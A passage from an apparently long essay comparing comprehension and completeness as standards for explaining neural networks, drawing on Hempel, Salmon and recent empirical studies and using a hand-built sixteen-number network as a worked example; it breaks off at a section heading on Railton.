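# Judging explanations of learned systems by human comprehension or by completeness

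## The two standards, and a small network to test them on

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers found through training, whereas an ordinary program depends on rules that somebody wrote. The best-known learned systems are neural networks. An explanation of a learned system is an account of why it behaves as it does, such as why a bank's model refused a particular applicant, or why a model that reads X-rays does well in one hospital and badly in another. People judge these explanations by two standards. By the standard of comprehension, an explanation is good if a person who studies it comes to understand the system. By the standard of completeness, an explanation is good if it is true and leaves out nothing relevant to what it explains, whether or not anyone can follow it.

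An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. A printout of every number inside a large network is true but unreadable, and a one-sentence summary of the network is probably false in some cases, though it is easy to read. The disagreement over these standards is older than learned systems. Carl Hempel, whose 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim started the modern debate about scientific explanation, held that words like "comprehensible" had no place in the logic of such explanation (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*).

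Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, requires explanations to be both true and comprehensible, and concedes that these requirements conflict. If someone asks why a model produced a certain output, a fully truthful reply could cite the whole model, the data, the training process and how each of these came about. Räz denies that this is an explanation, because it is far too much for anyone to grasp. So the explainer leaves things out or deliberately simplifies, and each simplification makes the account less true. Someone who favors completeness can answer that the size of human memory is a fact about humans and doesn't affect whether the long account explains the output.

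Even someone who judges explanations by completeness has to limit them to truths that bear on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species with perfect accuracy and still explain nothing about how the species develops or behaves.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of many small calculating units. In the standard description (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*), a unit multiplies each input by its own number, called a weight, then adds up the results and a further number called the bias. It then applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is max(0, sum), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1. If both inputs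 are 1, it outputs max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, it outputs 0.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The layers between the input and the output are called "hidden", which only means that their values are intermediate results. People often count the biases among the weights, since training sets both. Once they are set, the weights, biases and input determine the output.

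Training is the search for the network's weights. In the most familiar version, the developers start with a collection of examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph of an animal with the animal's name. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. The developers then test the network on examples they had held back, to see whether it does well on cases it wasn't trained on. Nobody picks the individual weights. When training ends, the developers have the full list of weights but may have no idea what they do together.

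### What there is to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. For Hempel and Oppenheim, the explanandum was a sentence describing the phenomenon, and the explanans was a set of sentences that account for it. Räz applies the words more loosely, to a question and its answer. If a window shattered because somebody threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the throw is part of the explanans.

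With a learned system, it matters a good deal what one wants to explain. It may be a single output, such as one refused loan, or the behaviour of the whole model over every input it could receive. Computer scientists call the first kind of explanation "local" and the second "global". Or one may want to explain why training produced a network that behaves this way, or why that network copes with examples it wasn't trained on. Räz reports that this last question has no satisfactory answer yet for large networks, which have so many adjustable numbers that one would expect them to fit their training examples and fail on new ones.

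The same information can fully answer one of these questions and be nearly useless for another. An input and all the weights together determine the output, but they don't explain how training produced those weights. Räz also warns against confusing what is to be explained (the explanandum) with what explains it (the explanans). An applicant who asks why the bank refused her isn't asking for an explanation of the model's inner workings, but she may well need them in the explanation of her refusal.

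### Feeling that one understands

Comprehension covers at least two things: the feeling of understanding and an ability that other people can test. The feeling is a poor guide to whether someone has the ability.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic demonstration of the "illusion of explanatory depth", by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote out, step by step, how four of them work. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms by more than they overestimated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the effect again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. *Subjective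 Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests, plausibly, that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce what it does.

Even experts can predict correctly without being able to explain why. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) retells a story about Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was most likely. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave in words was mistaken and would have led to wrong answers on slightly altered versions of the problem. The makers of a model that predicts well can likewise be unable to explain its predictions.

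*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people's understanding of systems that make recommendations to groups. Participants had to predict the model's output, answer what-if questions about changed inputs, and spot errors. Scores differed by task. The what-if questions were hard and took people nearly two minutes each, compared with less than one minute for either of the other tasks. A person may therefore count as understanding a system on one test but not on another.

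Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both the feeling and the ability while varying how correct the explanation was. They showed 200 people wiggly curves and told them that an AI had sorted the curves into two classes. The researchers had built the curves and the sorting rule themselves, so they knew the right explanation exactly. A curve belonged to one class if it had a peak added at a certain spot, and to the other if it had a valley there. Each curve carried a coloured band marking the stretch that had supposedly decided its class. For one group, the band covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers slid it sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone predicted how the AI would classify 20 more curves, this time without feedback.

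People given fully correct explanations got 69 per cent of their predictions right on average, where guessing would give 50. The other groups averaged 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent. In the fully correct group, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two lowest-scoring groups, 40 and 37 per cent agreed, even though their predictions were hardly better than guessing. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their performance only in the fully correct group, and only modestly.

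The truth of the explanations mattered in this experiment, but it was not enough. Of the 51 people who received perfect explanations, 28 got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right. Of the 23 who did better, only 12 could name the rule; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues are cautious about how few could name the rule, since a shape in a curve is hard to put into words. The setting was also artificial, with a simple rule and no real model behind it.

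Some studies measure only people's sense of understanding, which can be mistaken. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the kind of charts specialists use to explain models, with and without a language model's written interpretation. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in the system by 0.26. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood more. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might have produced an illusion of understanding, in which case the added trust would be unfounded.

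### Sixteen numbers

A very small network makes it possible to check both standards by hand. It has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each either 0 or 1; one can think of them as yes-or-no answers on an application form. It has three hidden units:

- h1 = max(0, a)
- h2 = max(0, b + c)
- h3 = max(0, b + c − 1)

The network approves the application when h1 + h2 − 2·h3 is at least 1, and otherwise refuses it. Each of the three hidden units has three weights and a bias, which makes twelve numbers, several of them zero. The final sum has three more weights (1, 1 and −2), and the threshold of 1 brings the total to sixteen.

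The part that handles *b* and *c* is a textbook example. Jurafsky and Martin, following an earlier textbook, use the same numbers to compute "exactly one of two", which no single unit can do. They point out that they chose the weights by hand, as I did for the network here; in a real case, training would find them. The unit h2 counts how many of *b* and *c* are 1. The unit h3 outputs 1 only if both are, and subtracting its output twice cancels the count of two. The unit h1 passes *a* along.

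There are eight possible applications. The last two columns show what a person would predict from each of two short rules.

| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 + h2 − 2·h3 | Network | Rule: a, or exactly one of b and c | Rule: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
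| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |

Suppose somebody asks which applications the network approves and receives the list of sixteen numbers with instructions for combining them. This answer gives the correct verdict in all 8 cases. A reader can work out any verdict from it by hand, but might do so for hours without noticing the pattern.

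The rule "approve if *a*, or if exactly one of *b* and *c*" is also right in all 8 cases, and it is short enough to remember. People can also use it to answer what-if questions. For example, the network refuses the applicant with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. According to the rule, changing any one of her three answers would have got her approved, and the table confirms this.

"Approve if *a*" is shorter still and right in 6 of 8 cases. It resembles what a surrogate model provides, which is a simpler model built to imitate a complicated one so that people can read it. Our applicant would learn from it that the network refused her because *a* was 0. She would conclude that only *a* could help her, because nothing in the wording indicates that there are two other ways to approval. The score of 6 out of 8 also makes the rule look better than it is, since "approve everybody" scores the same.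 "Approve if *a*" turns away two applicants whom the network accepts, while "approve everybody" lets in the two whom it refuses. How bad a partly false explanation is depends on which cases it gets wrong and who is relying on it, and a percentage alone shows neither.

The middle rule completely describes which applications the network approves, but not how the network reaches those decisions. One could replace h2 and h3 with max(0, b − c) and max(0, c − b), add all three hidden values together, and get the same final sum for all eight applications by different steps. Training does produce such variety. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports six qualitatively different solutions among 296 networks, each with two hidden units, that had learned "exactly one of two". Someone who wants the inner steps therefore also needs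 the remark about counting and cancelling, which takes only a couple of sentences, so the account stays short.

For this network, one short rule meets both standards, because a person can understand it and it gives the right answer for every application. But three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight cases, and thirty would allow more than a billion, too many for anyone to read through in a table. Shiffrin and colleagues name ChatGPT as an example of a model that often predicts well and that almost everyone finds hard to understand. The dispute over the two standards concerns systems like ChatGPT, for which nobody knows a short rule that is right in every case.

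## 1948 to 1965: Hempel separates explanation from anyone's understanding

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a mercury thermometer put into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, and the glass expands and leaves more room inside, so the mercury drops. Then the mercury warms too, and it rises because it expands much more than glass does.

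Some statements in this explanation describe the particular circumstances, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that somebody has put it into hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise. Hempel later called this pattern the deductive-nomological, or D-N, model ("nomological" means that it uses laws). In this model, conditions (C1, C2, ...) and laws (L1, L2, ...) together entail a sentence E, which describes the event.

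Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation fails without them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The sentences of the explanans are true.

They considered a weaker fourth condition, which would have required only strong evidence that the premises were true. But then an explanation could be correct while the evidence favored it and stop being correct when new findings came in. They thought it more sensible to say that such an explanation had never been correct, though people had once had good reason to believe it. Hempel later used the term "potential explanation" for an argument that has the right form but may have false premises. His example was phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from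 burning things.

The same argument can serve as a prediction if someone produces it before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. Many everyday explanations fail this test. For example, people say a car overturned because a tire blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

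Wesley Salmon, who became one of Hempel's best-known critics, recalls in *The First Decade (1948-57)* that the paper had rather little influence at first. Hempel gave the fullest statement of the theory in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), where he replied to several critics and admitted that he could not define "law", one of his central terms. If every member of a certain school board happens to be bald, that doesn't explain why Harry Smith, who sits on the board, is bald. But the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does help to explain why a particular gas expanded. We can also infer from the law that a gas nobody heated would have expanded if it had been heated at constant pressure, but we can't infer from the fact about the school board that a new member would be bald. Hempel thought this difference was real, but he found some flaw in every general criterion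 he examined.

### When the law gives only a probability

Hempel proposed a second model, called inductive-statistical, for laws that give only the probability of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a patient, John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. If most people who take penicillin for this infection recover, the statistical law and the fact that Jones took the drug explain his recovery. They make it highly probable, though they don't imply it. If the chance of recovery were below one half, the same information would not explain his recovery.

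Physicists had come to accept statistical laws as basic in quantum theory, so there might be no exceptionless law underlying the probabilities. Hempel therefore did not regard statistical explanations as failed deductive ones. He counted one as complete in its own way if it gave the outcome the stated probability.

But Hempel conceded that statistical explanations depend on what people know, though he did not make them depend on anyone's ability to follow them. If we learn that Jones had a strain of the infection that resists penicillin, his recovery becomes surprising and the old explanation no longer works, although everything in it is still true. A valid deduction doesn't have this problem, because its premises imply its conclusion whatever else we learn.

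### A refusal in deductive form

The sixteen-number network shows what a D-N explanation of a learned system might look like. It refused the applicant with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. Arithmetic alone can't explain this, because arithmetic implies nothing about what a physical machine does. We need a law about computers, roughly as follows:

- **Law:** A working computer of this make, given a program and an input, outputs whatever the program's instructions determine.
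- **Conditions:** The bank's computer is of this make and in working order. Its program consists of the network's formulas with their sixteen numbers. The applicant's answers are 0, 1 and 1.
- **Calculation:** h1 = max(0, 0) = 0, h2 = max(0, 1 + 1) = 2, and h3 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The final sum is 0 + 2 − 2·1 = 0, which is below the threshold of 1.
- **Conclusion:** The computer outputs "refuse".

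If the premises are true, this meets all four conditions. The sixteen numbers are among the particular conditions here. Philosophers asked much later whether a list of weights could itself be a law.

The same refusal has shorter derivations. Hempel pointed out that every D-N explanation implies a "minimal covering law", which links circumstances of just this kind to an outcome of just this kind. Here, the law is that any working computer of this make refuses when it runs this program on the answers 0, 1 and 1. Another derivation could use the generalization that such a computer approves an application if *a* is 1, or if exactly one of *b* and *c* is. If we accept these generalizations as laws, all three derivations meet Hempel's four conditions. He did think that science should look for laws of broad scope, but the conditions don't favor the derivation that a person can remember.

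They do exclude the still simpler rule "approve if *a*", because it is false. The network approves two of the four possible applications with *a* = 0. The rule is excluded even though it gives the right verdict for our applicant, whose *a* is 0, by valid reasoning. A statistical version fails too, because if all applications are equally common, an applicant with *a* = 0 has a one-in-two chance of refusal, which is not a high probability. So "because *a* was 0" can't explain a refusal. "Because *a* was 1" can explain an approval, since the network approves every application with *a* = 1.

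### Proving something, and proving it to someone

Hempel knew that people normally explain things to somebody. He wrote that to explain a fact to a person is to make it plain and intelligible to him. The same account may do this for one person and leave another baffled, while a third may see nothing to explain. Hempel called this the pragmatic sense of "explanation", meaning that it depends on the people involved.

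Hempel compared explanation with proof. A beginner in geometry may be convinced by an argument that a mathematician would not count as a proof, or be unable to understand one that a mathematician would accept. Psychologists can study what convinces different people, and Hempel mentioned Jean Piaget's work on the standards of proof that children accept at different ages. But mathematicians also have a concept of proof under which an argument in a formal system either proves a sentence or doesn't, regardless of who reads it. Hempel wanted a concept of scientific explanation that was equally independent of individual people, because scientists want their laws to hold, and their evidence to count, regardless of who does the testing.

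This is why he objected to the word "comprehensible" in the logic of explanation, though not elsewhere. He tells of a man who noticed that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood under the thermostat, so it warmed the thermostat and shut off the heating. Hearing this might satisfy the man completely, even if he knew nothing about how thermostats work. But someone can also have a perfectly good explanation and remain puzzled because he holds a false belief that makes the event seem impossible. He won't be satisfied until somebody corrects that belief.

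Hempel also argued against the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that explaining means reducing a situation to elements so familiar that we stop being curious. Hempel concluded that "familiarity breeds content, but no insight". Scientists often explain familiar things by unfamiliar ones. Everyone knows that the sky is dark at night, but in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers showed that, on some plausible assumptions about the stars, the whole sky should be enormously bright. The later explanation used the expansion of the universe, which is a much less familiar idea than a dark sky. And a familiar picture may explain nothing. Some writers accounted for telepathy by saying that minds are joined by a common subconscious, as islands are joined under the sea. The image is easy to grasp, but it gives us no way to know when to expect telepathy or how to test for it.

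The experiments on felt understanding described earlier give some support to this distrust. But neither they nor Hempel's examples against Bridgman show that an ability to predict or correct a system is equally irrelevant.

The comparison with proof has limits too. It shows that a non-relative notion can exist alongside the relative "explains it to this person", but not that explanation has such a notion. Logicians can say exactly what a proof is in a formal system, whereas Hempel had no definition of a law and admitted at the end of his essay that he had no full definition of explanation either. Weber, De Vreese and Van Bouwel (2016), in *How to Study Scientific Explanation?*, describe his model as an "explication", a precise concept proposed as a replacement for a vague one. They don't object to that, but they criticize Hempel for also making claims about what kind of understanding scientists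 seek and what kind they should seek, without collecting evidence for the first claim or arguing for the second.

### What a complete explanation would be

Scientists rarely write out their laws and conditions in full, so Hempel needed to say when an omission matters. If I say that butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan, I have left out the laws about butter and heat, but anyone could supply them. Hempel called such an explanation "elliptical" and considered it harmlessly incomplete.

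A "partial" explanation has a more serious gap. Hempel's example comes from Sigmund Freud, who one September found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes beneath the correct date. A patient had announced that she would arrive on October 20, and Freud, who had few patients at the time, decided that the slip expressed a wish that she were already there. Even if we grant a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes, it follows only that Freud would make some slip expressing this wish, not that he would write that particular date, because many other mistakes could have expressed it too.

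Hempel calls an explanation "deductively complete" if it implies the explanandum exactly as stated, so completeness depends on the sentence to be explained. In his example, someone heats and stretches a copper rod at the same time. Either the heating or the stretching alone is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but explaining how much longer it got requires both. Similarly, the rule "*a*, or exactly one of *b* and *c*" completely explains why the network refused our applicant, but not why its final sum was 0 rather than some other number below 1.

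Some explanations are too vague to count even as partial. Hempel called them "explanation sketches", outlines that further research might turn into a proper argument. He admitted that no sharp test distinguishes a sketch from an elliptical explanation. One has to judge what the speaker meant and what the speaker and audience took for granted. So Hempel had to consider the audience when he assessed explanations as people actually give them, although the finished derivation does not refer to the audience.

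Two stronger kinds of completeness are impossible on his view. The first is a complete explanation of what he called a concrete event, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in the year 79. A complete description of the eruption would have to include the temperature of the lava at every point, the fate of every person and animal in Pompeii, and even the fact that a museum in Naples displays some of the remains. Because the list has no end, nobody can fully describe the event, let alone explain everything about it. We can only explain particular facts about it, such as that it lasted a certain number of hours. The second is an explanation that also explains every law and fact it uses, which would require an endless series of further explanations.

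The philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that an acceptable explanation should at least accommodate all the known facts surrounding an event. Hempel thought this far too strict. If saboteurs blew up a bridge, we can explain its destruction without accounting for the shape and position of every fragment.

By Hempel's standard, a request for a complete explanation of a neural network is not yet definite, because an explanation must be of a fact stated in a sentence, and a network is an object. An explanation can be complete for the fact that the network refused a certain applicant, or that it refuses everyone who gives the same three answers, but no explanation can be complete for the network in all its aspects.

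### Did Hempel contradict himself?

Hempel wanted to keep comprehension out of the logic of explanation, but he wrote a lot about understanding. He held that a D-N argument "enables us to understand why the phenomenon occurred" by showing that we should have expected it, given the laws and the circumstances. At the end of the essay, he wrote that all scientific explanation seeks to provide "a systematic understanding of empirical phenomena".

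Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that Hempel seems to make: (1) whether a person understands something through an explanation depends on that person's beliefs and abilities, (2) whether the explanation is good does not depend on them, and (3) a good explanation is one that provides understanding. Together, these claims imply that the quality of an explanation both does and doesn't vary from person to person.

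The philosopher J. D. Trout, who criticizes relying on the feeling of understanding to identify good explanations, thought Hempel was inconsistent. According to Hu, Trout charged that Hempel held a firmly objective theory of explanation but was then "tempted by the allure of internal access", slipping back into judging explanations by what goes on in someone's mind.

Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, avoids the contradiction by distinguishing two senses of "understanding". Subjective understanding is a psychological state that varies from person to person, while objective understanding is just bringing the phenomenon under laws. Hempel's own writing gives good evidence for a distinction like this. He wrote of understanding "in the theoretical, or cognitive, sense", which he described as exhibiting the phenomenon as a special case of a general regularity. In 1966 he wrote that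 scientific explanation aims at "an objective kind of insight". I think this is enough to answer the charge of plain contradiction.

But if objective understanding is nothing more than explanation by laws, then saying that explanation provides understanding just means that explanation provides explanation. De Regt accepts that this makes understanding redundant in Hempel's theory, while Hu thinks this misreads Hempel. An explanation is a set of sentences, and sentences don't have insights or expectations. Salmon reports that Alberto Coffa called Hempel's whole conception "epistemic" because its explanations show that the event was to be expected.

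Hu instead proposes judging explanations by whether ideal scientists would understand them. An ideal scientist can tell whether the premises are true, follow the derivation, and apply the laws to other cases, and was puzzled by the question to begin with. Unlike real people, ideal scientists don't differ in what they understand, so explanations can be judged by the understanding they provide without making that judgment relative to any particular person. Hu acknowledges that Hempel never made this argument.

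Appealing to ideal scientists makes Hempel's claims consistent. But if ideal scientists can follow a derivation of any length, then an explanation that runs through billions of weights is as good for them as a short rule. Knowing that an ideal scientist would understand the explanation does not help the person who has to decide whether to trust the model.

### The flagpole and the hexed salt

A different set of objections leaves comprehension aside. They concern arguments that appear to satisfy all of Hempel's conditions and still don't explain anything.

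Suppose a flagpole is 10 meters high and the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the angle. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 meters long. This is a good explanation of the shadow's length. But we can also derive the height of the pole from the length of its shadow, using the same angle and the same law. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, yet hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 meters high because its shadow is 10 meters long.

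We can make the same kind of deduction with the network. It refuses only applicants with *a* = 0, so if it refused someone, we can deduce that her *a* was 0. But the refusal doesn't explain why she gave that answer.

Hempel discussed a similar case. A pendulum 100 centimeters long takes about two seconds to complete a full swing, and the law connecting length and period lets us derive either from the other. Yet people readily say that the length explains the period, and not the reverse. He suggested that this is because we can change the length at will and thereby change the period. But he didn't find this reason convincing, since we can also change the period at will by changing the length. Hu thinks Hempel would have said much the same about the flagpole and blamed our intuition on the mistaken belief that all explanations are causal.

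Hempel's reply seems weak to me. If we change the period by changing the length, that is a reason to say that the length explains the period. His argument also assumes that the pendulum stays in one place, but on the Moon it would swing more slowly at the same length. Weber and colleagues point out that Hempel and a later philosopher, Philip Kitcher, made opposite claims about whether scientists would get any understanding from the backward derivation, and that neither asked any scientists.

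In the second example, a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this hexed sample has been put in water, so it dissolves. In this story the premises are again true, and the conclusion again follows. The generalization even covers salt that nobody has hexed yet, since that salt would also dissolve if she hexed it. But the hex has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. An explanation of the network's approval would have the same flaw if it used the generalization that the network approves all applications with *a* = 1 that arrive on a Tuesday, because the day is irrelevant.

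Hempel could answer that "all hexed salt dissolves" isn't a genuine law. Hu gives this answer on his behalf to a similar example of Salmon's, in which a man who regularly takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, denying that such a generalization is a law requires a principled reason, and Hempel had no account of laws to supply one.

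Both examples show that an argument can be accurate and valid without being an explanation. The flagpole argument derives a cause, the pole's height, from its effect, the shadow, and the salt argument includes a hex that has no effect. An obvious remedy is to require explanations to cite causes. Hempel was unwilling to start from causation, because he thought that a claim about causes presupposes a law connecting cause and effect. But the flagpole argument already contains a law, so requiring one doesn't rule it out.

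## 1970 to 1989: Salmon looks for explanation in causes, and others bring the audience back

Many philosophers concluded from the flagpole and hexed salt examples that explanations have to cite causes. Wesley Salmon agreed, but he needed an account of what causes are. Salmon (1990) recalls in *Scientific Explanation* that around 1970 he hoped to build one from statistics alone.

### Dividing a class until nothing more makes a difference

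Salmon (1971) thought that philosophers had given surprisingly little systematic attention to explanations that aren't deductive. He proposed the statistical-relevance (S-R) model, in which a factor is relevant to an outcome within a group if the outcome is more or less probable among members with that factor than in the group as a whole. Birth control pills are relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, who have no chance of becoming pregnant whether or not they take them. Hexing salt is irrelevant to whether it dissolves, because hexed salt is no more likely to dissolve than other salt.

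To explain an individual's outcome, one divides the group by a relevant factor and keeps dividing the resulting classes until no further factor changes the outcome's probability in any of them. The explanation consists of the probability in the whole group, the probability in each final class, and the individual's class.

The sixteen-number network shows how this works. Suppose that all eight possible applications are equally common.

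| Class | Applications | Approved | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 6 | 6/8 |
| a = 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| a = 0 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| a = 0, exactly one of b and c is 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a = 0, both or neither of b and c is 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The network approves everyone in the class with *a* = 1, so only the class with *a* = 0 needs further division. The last two rows show the result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the model, the final classes must also differ in probability, so the two classes with probability 1 merge. That leaves a first class of applicants with *a*, or with exactly one of *b* and *c*, and a second class of everybody else. These are the two sides of the short rule that a person can remember. The explanation of our applicant's refusal is that the network approves 6/8 of all applicants, everyone in the first class and nobody in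 the second, and that she is in the second. The day of the week is left out because Tuesday's applicants are approved at the same rate as everyone else.

Finding the right division can be harder than checking it. *b* is irrelevant on its own, since the network approves three of the four applicants with *b* = 1 and three of the four with *b* = 0. The same is true of *c*. Even among applicants with *a* = 0, knowing only *b* leaves the chance of approval at one half. Someone who tested the three answers one at a time would wrongly conclude that only *a* matters. Salmon's definition rules out dividing the applicants by *a* alone, because *b* and *c* together change the probability, but it provides no method for finding such combinations.

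Salmon's explanations, unlike Hempel's, are not arguments and needn't make the outcome probable. Suppose half of all patients with a streptococcus infection recover quickly, but only one in ten do if they have a resistant strain and receive no treatment. If an untreated patient with a resistant strain recovers quickly, Salmon would explain it by saying which class the patient belongs to and how probable a quick recovery is in that class. The same information would have explained a slow recovery. Salmon accepted this, though he knew many people would find it odd. If the outcome is genuinely random, nothing further distinguishes the patients who recover quickly from those who don't, so we understand either result equally well.

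The S-R model sets a standard of completeness that doesn't depend on whether a reader understands the explanation. An explanation is correct if it includes every relevant factor, leaves out every irrelevant one and gets the probabilities right. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon admits that a full division of cases by relevant factors would usually have "a horrendous number of cells". In sociology or economics the division might never end, because researchers could nearly always find another relevant factor. For a network that always gives the same verdict on the same input, the division ends with two classes, but specifying which applicants belong in each might take an enormously long list.

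Once the division is finished and each class has a probability of 1 or 0, no fact about the hidden units can change those probabilities, so two networks that reach the same verdicts by different steps get the same explanation. Relevance is also symmetric. A refusal makes it more probable that the applicant's *a* was 0, so the S-R model has the flagpole problem too.

Statistics can't always show what causes what. Falling air pressure makes a barometer drop and also brings a storm. If instead the barometer's drop lowered the air pressure, and the low pressure brought the storm, the three events could show the same pattern of probabilities. By 1980 Salmon had given up on defining causes by statistics alone.

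### Scuffed baseballs and chalky billiard balls

Salmon's next theory, the causal-mechanical model, begins with physical processes. A process is causal if it can carry a mark. If somebody scuffs a baseball, the scuff stays on the ball as it travels, without further intervention. Someone can also change the shape of a moving shadow by putting a hand in the light, but the change disappears when he takes the hand away. Salmon called things like the shadow pseudo-processes.

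Two causal processes interact if they meet and both change in ways that last. Colliding billiard balls do this, whereas two rays of light that cross continue unchanged. An interaction may involve chance. When a photon hits an electron, physics gives only the probabilities of the angles at which they leave. To explain an event, one traces the processes and interactions that led up to it and describes those that make up the event itself.

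According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Salmon held that even a demon who knew all the laws and the exact state of the universe, and could therefore predict everything, would lack scientific understanding. The demon would have no concept of causal relevance and couldn't tell a real process from a pseudo-process. If Salmon was right, counting someone's correct predictions does not fully measure their understanding.

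But the model doesn't make clear which features of a process explain the outcome. In 1995 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a cue stick gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smudge of chalk, which the ball carries to the collision. Both are marks on a causal process, but only the momentum explains how the balls move afterwards. The birth control pills that Salmon had used against Hempel raise the same difficulty. They dissolve in a man's stomach and enter his blood by causal processes, but they have nothing to do with why he isn't pregnant.

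The same problem arises in a computer that runs the small network. Suppose the computer also stores the date of each application. The date makes no difference to the verdict, but a list of the causal processes inside the machine wouldn't show this, because the electrical signals that carry the date are as real as those that carry *a*, *b* and *c*.

Salmon revised his theory in 1994, partly because Kitcher had found counterexamples to its account of marks. Salmon also disliked defining a causal process by what would happen if somebody marked it. He now defined it as a process that transmits a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. This doesn't answer Hitchcock, because a billiard ball has momentum, spin and perhaps charge, and the definition doesn't identify which one matters. In 1997 Salmon conceded the point and proposed that an explanation needs both causal processes and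 statistical relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this combination, since rival causal accounts can agree on the statistics but differ in ways that facts about the processes don't settle.

Its entry also discusses a gas that expands into a larger container. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so nobody can trace them all. Even if someone did, the account would omit a fact relevant to the final pressure, that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same result. This is a problem for anyone who equates completeness with the amount of causal detail, because a full record of the paths doesn't show how little most of that detail mattered.

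### Epistemic, modal and ontic

Salmon came to think that philosophers disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what an explanation is for. Drawing on work by D. H. Mellor and Alberto Coffa, he distinguished three conceptions. On the epistemic conception, which he attributed to Hempel, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. On the modal conception, it shows that the event had to happen. On the ontic conception, which Salmon himself held, it shows how the event fits into the patterns, causal or otherwise, that exist in the world.

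Salmon was surprised to find two of these conceptions in Hempel's long essay. It starts from the epistemic conception, but at the end Hempel writes that explanations show how phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", meaning a web of laws. Salmon counts this as an ontic formulation.

In a deterministic world the conceptions are hard to tell apart. Given the network's sixteen numbers, a working computer and the answers 0, 1 and 1, the refusal was to be expected, had to happen, and has a definite place in the chain of causes. The conceptions differ when an event is unlikely. An atom of uranium-238 has a tiny chance of decaying in any short interval, yet some atoms do. The decay didn't have to happen and nobody should have expected it, so on the modal and epistemic conceptions it seems to have no explanation. The philosopher Peter Railton thought we could explain it by deriving the probability from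 quantum theory, applying it to this atom, and adding that the atom did decay. In his view, this explains the decay "to the hilt", because there is no further reason to find.

Coffa went further than Salmon. He held that the explanation of an event is whatever produced it, and that it exists whether or not anybody discovers it. On his view, the sentences in a textbook only report the explanation. Carl Craver later defended a similarly strong view. If Coffa is right, comprehension can be a standard only for reports of explanations, and so can completeness, because the causes don't leave anything out.

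### Railton's ideal text

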